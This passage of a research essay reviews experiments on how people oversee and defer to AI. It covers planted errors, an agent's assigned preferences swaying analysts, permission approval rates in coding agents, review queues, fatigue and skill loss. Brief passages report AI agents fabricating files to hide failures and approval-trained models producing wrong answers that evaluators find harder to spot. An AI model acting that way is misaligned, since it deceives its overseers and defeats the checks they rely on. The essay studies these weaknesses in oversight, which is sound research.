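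The reason it failed is less clear. Participants who decided first gave initial answers that were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, but they became less confident in their own answers as the AI got worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led them to doubt themselves when they and the AI disagreed. This was reasonable given what they knew. If the AI really is right 96% of the time and a physician 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in about 86% of their disagreements. A person who decides first learns that she disagrees with the AI, but not which of them is wrong. The trivia players in the quiz tournaments, who also decided first and rarely gave up a correct answer, had much better reason to trust their own answers.

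Advertised accuracy also matters in signal detection theory, because an overseer can only set her threshold by the error rate she expects. If she expects 4% of outputs to be wrong, she will rarely object, even when every output is wrong.

A study by Dratsch and colleagues fits this explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists in the study rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

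The worked example's arithmetic implies that readers who face 30% errors should object often. These readers mostly did not, perhaps because they had come to expect a reliable product after ten good suggestions. If so, some laboratory tests overstate how well people oversee AI by less than their high error rates suggest. Participants who believe the AI is nearly always right may already use the same threshold for objecting that they would use at work. If they do, making errors rare would change little. Experimenters could check by asking participants how often they think the AI is wrong. But beliefs about the error rate can't fully explain deference, since Skitka's students overestimated the rate and still followed most of the bad instructions.

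Neither study tested an AI that is wrong once in a hundred outputs. The heart-sound experiment comes closest in its first block, where each person encountered only one error.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Dratsch's and Schlicker's teams chose which outputs would be wrong. Schlicker and colleagues tried to make the errors realistic by including more false positives than false negatives in the first three blocks, since real recommendation systems tend to err that way. But a real heart-sound program would probably fail on particular recordings, such as those with a faint murmur or a lot of noise, and a physician may find the same recordings hard.

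The overlap between the AI's errors and the physician's own could matter a great deal. Suppose a physician is right on 80% of recordings overall but on only 50% of the difficult ones. If researchers plant errors at random, she would get four out of five of those recordings right on her own. If the AI errs only on difficult recordings, she would get half of them right. Her skill is the same in both cases, but in the second she has no reason to object to many of the errors, because she would have made them herself.

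Fixing an AI's known faults makes the remaining ones harder to see. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in a large batch of outputs, 80 easy to notice and 20 hard. Reviewers notice 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones, and the developer corrects every error they notice.

| | Errors left | Share that reviewers notice | Errors that get past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 68% | 32 |
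| After one round of fixes | 32 | 50% | 16 |
| After two rounds | 16 | 32% | 11 |

Errors become both rarer and harder to see, even though the reviewers have not changed. A laboratory test that used the original errors would make reviewers seem twice as good at catching errors in the finished product as they are. But two thirds fewer errors now get past them. The acceptance rate can therefore rise while the system gets safer, and an employer who looks only at that rate might conclude that the system is getting less safe.

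Training on human approval can select for hidden errors more directly, because it rewards wrong answers that raters mistake for right ones. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that this kind of training made a model's wrong answers harder to spot. Human evaluators with limited time became more likely to approve them, although the model had not become correspondingly better at the tasks. In signal detection terms, the evaluators' sensitivity fell because the outputs had changed. The AI agents' fabrication of files to hide their failures is a more active form of the problem. Experiments that use handmade wrong answers would miss both effects.

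Natural errors are sometimes easier to catch than planted ones. Language models sometimes make mistakes that no competent person would make, such as citing a court case that doesn't exist, and a single search exposes them. Experimenters can plant unusually tempting errors, as Shaw and Nave did, and these may be harder to reject than most of a real system's mistakes. Planted errors can therefore bias results in either direction, so each experiment needs its own comparison with a real system's errors.

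To make that comparison, researchers would have to collect a deployed system's actual errors and mix them with its correct outputs at a realistic rate. The mammography study shows that this is possible when the correct answer is established later. It used biopsy-confirmed cancers, including some that an earlier reader had missed. There may never be a comparable test of whether a summary of a planning dispute was accurate, or whether a recommendation correctly identified the family that most needed a social worker.

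## Ambiguous decisions and persuasive explanations

Some decisions have no answer that anyone could show to be correct, even years later. An analyst who evaluates an advice service for farmers can measure success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Both measures are defensible, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the service works. If an AI suggests one and the analyst uses it, she has deferred without accepting an error, so her decision can't be included in a measure of how often people accept wrong advice.

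Ambiguous decisions are common in professional work. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) points out that a research question rarely has only one valid analysis, and that different choices can produce different conclusions from the same data. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts can leave the coding and calculations to an AI agent and still make the important decisions themselves. If that assumption is right, we would expect professionals to defer less on ambiguous questions than laboratory participants do on puzzles. But if people overrule an AI mainly when its output contradicts something they know, we would expect professionals to defer more, because a defensible choice wouldn't contradict anything they know.

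### Measuring influence

Counting how often people agree with an AI does not show how much it influences them. Suppose 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare without help. An AI that recommends it and has no influence will still get 80% agreement.

The solution is to decide by coin flip which option the AI favours. If the options are A and B, then:

influence = share choosing A when the AI favours A − share choosing A when the AI favours B

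With the AI that nobody heeds, 80% of analysts choose yield per hectare whichever way the coin lands, so the AI's influence is zero. Its average agreement is 50%, because 80% of analysts agree with it when it favours the popular option and 20% when it favours the other. With an AI that everybody obeys, influence and average agreement are both 100%. In general, influence equals twice the average agreement, minus 100%.

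If nobody picks an option merely because the AI opposed it, influence is also the share of decisions in which the person would have taken whichever option the AI favoured.

### Fifty analysts and an agent with a preference

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this method in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study published in October 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They recruited people with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, running on the model Claude Opus 4.8. Another 11 chose to work without an agent. Everyone evaluated an advice programme at a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or discontinue it.

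Each analyst had to make four choices, and *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options for some of them. Analysts could measure success by yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. They could compare farms by adjusting for differences in their levels of output or by using difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. They could evaluate every member farm or only those enrolled in the programme. They also had to choose how to weight the data.

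For each choice, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had to make the best honest case for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to abandon the option if the evidence pointed the other way. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

They followed it on 86% of these decisions, so its influence was 72 percentage points. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the agreement on each choice, from which the formula gives the approximate influence:

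| Choice | Followed the agent | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting of the data | 90% | 80 points |
| Method of comparison | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | 81% | 62 points |

Some analysts had expressed a preference before the agent made its case. They changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The 6% is a baseline for how often people change their minds without any disagreement. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 53 percentage points, which is large but smaller than the 72 points for all decisions. Taking a side early may have made analysts harder to persuade, or those who did so may have held firmer views.

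Influence can also be calculated for questions with a right answer, so the analysts' results can be roughly compared with those from the laboratory. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the chatbot's influence on whether people solved the puzzles was about 40 points. The analysts' agent had a much larger influence, at 72 points, but it was working alongside them, while the puzzle-solvers consulted the chatbot on only about half of the questions.

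Professionals do not always follow AI this readily. The recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul's experiment gave the AI little weight, but they saw only a grade, whereas the analysts had an agent that argued for its choice and could carry it out at once. The agent's arguments, its ability to act, or the difference in profession could explain why the analysts followed the AI more readily.

### The final recommendation

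A coin flip also decided which final recommendation the agent favoured, but this had less effect. Expanding the programme was recommended by 54% of analysts when the agent favoured it and 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. With about 25 analysts in each group, the difference was four or five people.

Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 points in their main analysis (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that the unadjusted result was significant (p = 0.037), but that both p-values come from one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, and neither would be below the usual threshold of 0.05. The agent's preference also raised by 23 points the share of analysts whose recommendation did not fit their own estimate, but this too could be chance (p = 0.110).

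By the time they made a recommendation, the analysts had an estimate of how much the programme raised productivity and a threshold of 3–4% to compare it with, according to Obozrevatel. This made the last decision closer to a laboratory task, because a number on the screen could contradict the agent.

However, the number itself depended on the four earlier choices. The agent's preferences on those choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The difference amounts to at most ten or so analysts, and the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance. If the result holds up, a manager who lets an agent shape the analysis but makes the final decision herself has less control than she thinks.

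### Whether the analysts were persuaded

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% of those surveyed rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Mediafax reports that analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident as the rest. Those who felt the recommendation was their own had followed the agent about as much as those who gave it more of the credit.

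An analyst who repeats a good argument may still have thought about it. People often pick up arguments from colleagues and textbooks without crediting them, and the agent's arguments were honest. Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that their participants may have been convinced instead of just going along. But each analyst heard a strong case for only one option, chosen by coin flip. If she would have found the opposite case equally convincing, her conviction is not an independent check on the agent.

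The same preference can also make separate analyses look more independent than they are. If two analysts work separately without an agent and are equally likely to choose either option each time, they will make the same four choices about 6% of the time. If both use an agent with the same preferences and follow it at the rates in the table, they will match about 34% of the time, assuming the four choices are unrelated. A ministry that commissioned two reports could then mistake agreement caused by the agent's preferences for independent confirmation.

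That risk depends on how consistent an agent's preferences are outside the experiment. Miao and colleagues found that AI agents reproduce much of the variation in how human researchers analyse the same data, so two runs of the same agent may analyse it differently.

### How far the result carries

The experiment used professionals, a realistic task and a current AI agent, so it is closer to real work than most tests of deference. But it covers only one task, one profession and one model. The researchers also strengthened the agents' preferences so that they could measure the effect. An agent with a mild preference might mention both options and sway fewer people.

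Because every option was defensible, the 86% figure doesn't measure how many bad suggestions the analysts would have accepted. They might have rejected a method that was plainly wrong. The experiment also doesn't show that ambiguity increased deference, because it included no clear-cut decisions for comparison. It can't show that an AI has more influence than a person would, since no human colleague argued the same cases.

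The agent may have helped with the parts of the task that had right answers. Three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 without one. The median time was 65 minutes with an agent and 90 without. The 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so the agent may not have caused either difference. But an agent could plausibly prevent technical mistakes while also making decisions that its user is supposed to make. An employer who counted only mistakes would not notice the agent making those decisions.

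### Hard questions with right answers

A question can also be hard for a person even though somebody knows the answer. Such questions are useful because researchers can tell whether the AI's advice made the person's answer better or worse.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave online participants questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini was least confident. The questions ranged from expert knowledge to spotting deception. Some participants answered alone, and others first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants working alone got 28.4% right, and those who saw the suggestions got 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

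Seeing the model's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Weighted by how often the model was right and wrong, these gains average to the overall improvement of 9.9 points, about two thirds of which came from questions the model got right. People improved mostly by taking good suggestions, and there is little sign that they got better at correcting bad ones.

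Still, the wrong suggestions did not lower people's overall accuracy, unlike those from Shaw and Nave's chatbot. Showing two answers may have signalled that the model was unsure, and the second answer may sometimes have been correct. Participants who knew few of the answers also had little accuracy to lose. Xu's team did not test showing only one suggestion, so these explanations remain untested.

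Their results also suggest a limit on how many errors a reviewer can catch by knowing the answer. Across the wider set of questions, the model was wrong on about 31%. People working alone were right, and the model wrong, on 8.9% of all questions, which is about 29% of the model's errors. A reviewer could catch more by noticing flaws in the model's reasoning, but she would have to know where to look, and the model's confidence would be little help because it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

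An overseer who can't judge an AI's answer to a question herself may rely on how well it does on other questions. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use such evidence. In the study, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing that they would earn 50 cents if it succeeded.

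Participants bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep the same success rate and cared only about average earnings would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so they had reason to expect less success than in the demonstration. But their bids fell by only 6 cents, compared with 20 in this calculation, so they seem to have underreacted to the tool's record.

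The average bid to use a tool was only about a cent lower after it failed on simple diagrams than after it failed on hard ones, and the difference was not significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected the simple failures to deter people more, because a tool that fails at something easy seems unpredictable. If the result holds for oversight, an obvious blunder will not make people much warier of the same AI's harder judgements. But the experiment measured whether people would pay to use a tool, not whether they would accept its mistakes.

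### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Designers often hope that an AI's reasons will help people catch its errors. Experiments have mostly disappointed them, and sometimes people with explanations accepted more wrong answers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. A simple version of the argument is that a person should check when:

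chance that the AI is wrong × value of a right answer > effort of the cheapest check

Suppose an AI that is wrong 20% of the time tells someone which exit a maze leads to, and a right answer is worth 100 seconds of her effort. If she accepts the AI's answer unchecked, she loses the equivalent of 20 seconds on average, so she should check only if that takes less than 20 seconds. If solving the maze herself takes 60 seconds, she will accept the answer. If the AI also draws the route and she can trace it in 10 seconds, she will check. A written description that takes 50 seconds to follow won't lead her to check. If the maze is easy enough to solve in 10 seconds, she will check with or without an explanation.

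Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning in five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance. On harder mazes, participants who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the AI's answer, and the reduction was larger when the explanations took less effort to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right, as the formula predicts. By the same formula, the person in the example would solve even the hard maze herself if a right answer were worth 400 seconds to her.

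To check a written explanation of an answer about a passage, a person has to read the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question. If an explanation saves no effort, there is little reason to expect people to use it. This could explain many of the earlier disappointing results.

The formula also shows why ambiguous decisions are different. A drawn route can be tested by seeing whether it reaches the exit or runs into a wall, but there is no such test for an argument for measuring yield per hectare. The analyst can check whether the agent described the data correctly, but no amount of checking will show her that the other measure was right, so making the check easier doesn't help her settle the question.

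### When the options are close

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied decisions that lie between the maze and the judgement call. The 200 online participants matched each short biography to one of five occupations with a classifier's help, the same task as in the experiment on long series of questions. For about half of them, the classifier highlighted the words that had most influenced its prediction.

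A harder biography was not longer or more laborious. It was one on which people disagreed. Zhang and colleagues calculated its difficulty from the answers of participants who had not seen a prediction:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 if everyone chooses the same occupation and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five options. The biographies with wrong predictions scored from 0.10, where 92% of people chose the same occupation, to 0.66, where 47% did. Most people can agree on a wrong answer, so the score measures only how close the options seem.

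People accepted more wrong predictions as difficulty increased. On easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words as explanations accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who did not. This advantage shrank as the options became closer, and on the hardest biographies people with explanations accepted slightly more. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, the effect reverses near a score of 0.5, where about 60% of people would have agreed without help.

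The evidence for this turning point is moderate. The effect of explanations on acceptance of wrong predictions changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). When the researchers compared acceptance with how often people had picked the same wrong answers without AI, the groups with and without explanations did not differ significantly at any level of difficulty. Even on easy biographies, seeing a wrong prediction made people in both groups more likely to choose that occupation.

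Explanations helped more on hard mazes but less on hard biographies. A hard maze takes more effort but still has one clear solution, which an explanation can make easier to verify. A hard biography can fit more than one occupation, as when someone operates on patients and lectures at a university. Highlighting "university" shows why the program predicted "professor", but a reader who can't decide between professor and surgeon still can't tell whether that prediction is right.

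The second kind of difficulty is closer to much professional work. Zhang and colleagues note that one medical image may take no longer to examine than another but leave the diagnosis much less clear. They suggest that an AI could cite medical literature relevant to the diagnosis, or help a doctor compare several hypotheses without recommending one.

### Explanations from language models

Highlighted words are a crude form of explanation. A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so its explanations could be more useful than highlighting, or more misleading.

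Experiments since 2025 give little direct evidence of how explanations affect deference to AI, because few of them separate the explanation from the answer. Everyone in Xu's experiment who saw the model's suggestions also saw its explanations. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short rationale with each answer, and the analysts' agent always argued for its preference. None of these experiments shows how many people would have followed the AI without its reasons.

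*AI Knows Best?* comes closer by comparing tutors with online workers. The tutors' small advantage disappeared when the AI added written reasons without highlights, so such reasons may weaken the protection that expertise gives. The result doesn't show that explanations increased deference in general.

Xu and colleagues also tried giving people something they could check. The model divided each question into smaller ones, answered them, and asked participants for help where it was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve it on tasks that involved spotting deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions dealt with what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Dividing a question probably helps only when people can check the answers to the smaller questions and those answers settle the original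 one.

### Which findings should reverse

If explanations work by making checks cheaper, several laboratory results should change when no check can settle the decision:

| Result in the laboratory | What to expect in ambiguous work | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations reduce over-reliance more on harder tasks | They help less, and may increase deference, as the options get closer | Zhang and colleagues found less benefit on close decisions; an increase is only a trend |
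| Explanations that are easier to understand lead people to accept fewer errors | A clearer one-sided argument persuades more people | No direct test |
| Paying for right answers reduces over-reliance | Such pay has no effect, because there is no right answer to reward | No direct test |

So researchers have shown that the benefit of explanations can disappear, but not that explanations can do harm. The closest biographies in Zhang's experiment still had a right answer, and nearly half of the participants agreed on one option. The analysts faced decisions without a right answer, but they all heard the agent's arguments, so they can't be compared with analysts who didn't.

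Feedback should matter too, since explanations were associated with better results mainly in experiments that gave people feedback. Someone who chooses between two defensible measures of success will never learn whether she chose the right one. If feedback is what makes explanations useful, experience with such decisions will not teach her when to discount an agent's arguments.

Researchers could test for a reversal by repeating the farm analysis with three versions of the agent, each with a randomly assigned preference. One would state its preference without reasons, another would argue for it as before, and a third would state it and then present the best case for both options. If the agent had as much influence without reasons as with them, the analysts were probably deferring to it or saving effort. If it had little influence without reasons but a lot with them, its arguments were persuading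 the analysts. If it had less influence when it presented both cases than when it argued only for its preference, much of the 72 points came from analysts hearing only one side.

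## Short time, fatigue and long use

Analysts in the farm experiment typically spent more than an hour on one evaluation. Many overseers have less than a minute for each output, and they review outputs all day for months. Hurry, tiredness, complacency and lost skills work differently and take different lengths of time to appear, though critics of human oversight tend to mention them together. A deadline takes effect at once, tiredness builds up within a shift, complacent habits form over weeks and skills fade over months. A one-hour experiment can easily include a deadline, but it will miss most of the other effects.

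### A deadline on each decision

Anchoring is one explanation of why deadlines might increase deference. People start from the first answer they see and adjust it as they think, so someone who runs out of time stops closer to that answer. If it came from the AI, she ends up deferring to the AI.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of deadlines in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Online participants played doctors prescribing medicines to sick aliens. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and the rules for choosing a medicine, so participants had all the information they needed. Two medicines would work, one better than the other. A simulated AI recommended the better one 60% of the time, the second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

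One group of participants saw the recommendation and a short explanation from the start, and a second group decided before seeing either. A third group got a random mix of these two arrangements and working without help, and a fourth group never had help. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second countdown for each alien but could keep working after it ran out.

In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without the timers. They earned one point for choosing the best medicine and half a point for the second-best. Over-reliance meant giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

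| | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Deciding first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

The timers clearly raised over-reliance only among people who saw the AI's answer first. The smaller changes in the other two groups could be due to chance.

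Some of the extra deference made sense because the AI alone would have scored 0.70, slightly better than an unhurried person without help and much better than a hurried one. Time pressure lowered scores by 0.03 points per alien for people who saw the AI's answer first, compared with 0.15 for those without AI.

But the hurried participants also treated more aliens. A rough calculation from the average times suggests that people who saw the AI first treated about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without the timers and 29 with them. They would have accepted two or three poor recommendations without the timers and about seven with them. For an employer who cares about the number of bad decisions, that increase matters more than the change in the rate.

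Deadlines don't always raise deference. In Swaroop's first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance among those who saw the AI first was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.13). People who had worked with a timer kept up the faster pace after it was removed, so the blocks without timers didn't represent unhurried work well. In Shaw and Nave's study, people also followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with a 30-second limit as without one.

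Swaroop and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues in which participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's answer. Giving them less time to reconsider afterwards usually made them rely on the AI less. Anchoring can explain this result too, because participants started from their own answers and had little time to move away from them.

An hour is therefore long enough to study deadlines, and the results partly support the view that ordinary tests understate deference. A test without a deadline probably underestimates deference among hurried workers who see the AI's answer first, but its estimate may be about right, or even too high, for those who decide before seeing it.

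### More outputs than people can review

At work, time pressure often comes from a queue rather than a time limit. In *Algorithm Reliance*, a laboratory experiment by Snyder, Keppler and Leider, participants served customers with an algorithm's advice and were more willing to use it when customers arrived faster. In an earlier version, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), they report that this effect grew over time because busier participants got more experience with the algorithm and more feedback about it. Since busy workers also see more of the AI's outputs, the effects of time pressure and of experience with the AI can be hard to separate.

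In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined 196,212 pull requests, or code changes submitted for review, from 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The developers mostly used Cursor and Claude Code, and by the end of the study period the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

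The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
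| an automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Together with the growth in volume, these figures suggest that the number of pull requests no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful reviews and to have approved most of the extra work without comment.

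This shows that people reviewed less, but not that they let more errors through. Reviewers may say nothing because they read the code and found nothing wrong. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change also fell slightly, when a large increase in faulty code should have raised it. However, people can undo a fault only after noticing it, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The firm also gave developers unlimited use of AI tools, so its volume may have grown more than at most firms.

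Evidence from public code is harder to interpret. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may have produced most of it. Among contributors whom the paper classes as fleet operators, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the use of AI agents became detectable, and it later fell below 30%.

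Volume can also limit oversight outside software. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* reports that hotel managers in a study by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner found it difficult to adjust room prices because a program recommended so many of them. A manager may leave a price alone because she hasn't got to it, which is deference but tells us little about her trust in the program.

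Laboratory experiments can reproduce a long review queue, but they rarely include the organisation's response to it. The company in He's study replaced some human reviews with automated ones, and an experiment in which every output goes to a person would miss that change.

### Tiredness within a shift

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline a vigilance decrement. One theory is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, and another is that the mind wanders when little happens. Watchers may also have become less willing to report double jumps because the jumps were rare, which would explain part of the decline.

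An hour is long enough for this kind of decline to appear, and the decline may have contributed to the rise in over-reliance across Zhang's 50 biographies. But Mackworth's watchers had no AI to defer to. A volunteer at the end of a one-hour session is also not in the same state as a nurse at the end of a 12-hour night shift.

No published study appears to measure how often people accept wrong AI outputs at different points in their real shifts. The claim that tired overseers defer more is plausible, but it rests on research about other tasks. Fatigue could also make deferring more sensible, as the deadlines did, because a tired person's judgement gets worse while the AI's doesn't.

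An employer could measure the effect of tiredness by slipping known errors into people's work at random times, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Comparing how often the same people catch errors early and late would separate tiredness from differences in skill. If people accept 40% of the errors when fresh and 50% when tired, a simple comparison would need about 770 planted errors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than the 50 cancers Evans and colleagues inserted.

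### Habits formed over weeks

Someone who is well rested may still stop checking an AI, because each correct output gives her another reason to accept the next one.

Spatola (2024) studied a short-term version of this in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, which compared chatbots that gave instructions, answers or both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he writes that people relied more over time on help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers. He says this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance. He doesn't report the size of these effects in the 2026 article. The mechanism he proposes could plausibly operate at work, because employers often buy AI systems for their quick answers.

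Better AI may encourage the habit further. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate job applications with AI of different quality. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI were less accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. People may put in less effort as soon as they believe the AI is good, even without weeks of use, but a system that proves reliable over months would give them the same reason to relax.

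People can also learn a way of using AI within a single session. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) used the alien task again, and its exploratory analysis suggests that people who had seen only AI-first recommendations learned a different strategy from those who had seen a mixture. A short experiment can therefore show a habit beginning to form, but not how strong it becomes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so a one-hour test covers about a twentieth of an average week's use.

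Anthropic's records cover longer periods. By default, Claude Code has long required users to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file, unless they chose automatic approval. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's 2026 study, new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%.

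Experienced users may have learned to watch the agent's work as a whole instead of approving every step. But someone who has turned on automatic approval can no longer reject individual actions and has to interrupt the agent to stop it, so more interruptions don't prove closer attention. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted on The Greek Courier, adds that some users may just have changed a default they disliked. People who give up on the tool early never reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group probably trusted it more to begin with.

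### Why a 97% approval rate can mean two things

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate alone isn't enough to conclude that users approve requests carelessly, though it looks that way.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the rest. A careless reviewer also rejects 30, but picks them at random, so on average only about one of them is dangerous. Both reviewers have an approval rate of 97%. Anthropic says that most requests are likely to be for safe, routine commands.

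Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic ran a test in which this was known, and the website Hyrax reports the results. Testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous ones, caught 89%.

People here accepted about 86% of the wrong advice, which is strong evidence that approving commands one at a time is a weak safeguard. The cause of the decline is less clear. People who had seen 50 requests could have been tired, used to approving, or busy with a more complicated task. If fewer people reached that point, those who did may also have differed from the rest. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with its own automatic system, so an independent test would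 be useful.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual requests. That may be right, but people can also reject a sound plan because they want something else. Neither the 39% nor the 97% measures how often people catch bad plans or dangerous commands.

### Loss of skill over months

People who rely on AI may also lose the skill to do the work themselves, as Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" suggests. An overseer could then check every output carefully and still miss errors she would once have recognised.

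The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to spot growths. After that, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used the AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

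Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so something else could have changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. After the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with its help, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Randomised trials have usually found that this kind of AI increases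 detection, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop, unless the doctors lost more skill than the AI could make up for.

Three months also seems short for such experienced people to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark growths. If the clinics switched the AI off completely, that habit should fade within days or weeks, while a lost skill would take practice to recover.

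The study measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how often they accepted its mistakes. Still, doctors with weaker unaided judgement should find the AI's mistakes harder to catch, and they would also have more reason to defer to it. A hospital's doctors could therefore agree with the AI more often while becoming less useful as a check on it.

A one-hour experiment could not show this kind of skill loss, and volunteers who have never done the task have no skill to lose. A better test would introduce the AI at some clinics before others, in random order, and regularly measure how well every doctor performs without it.

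### Penalties for overruling

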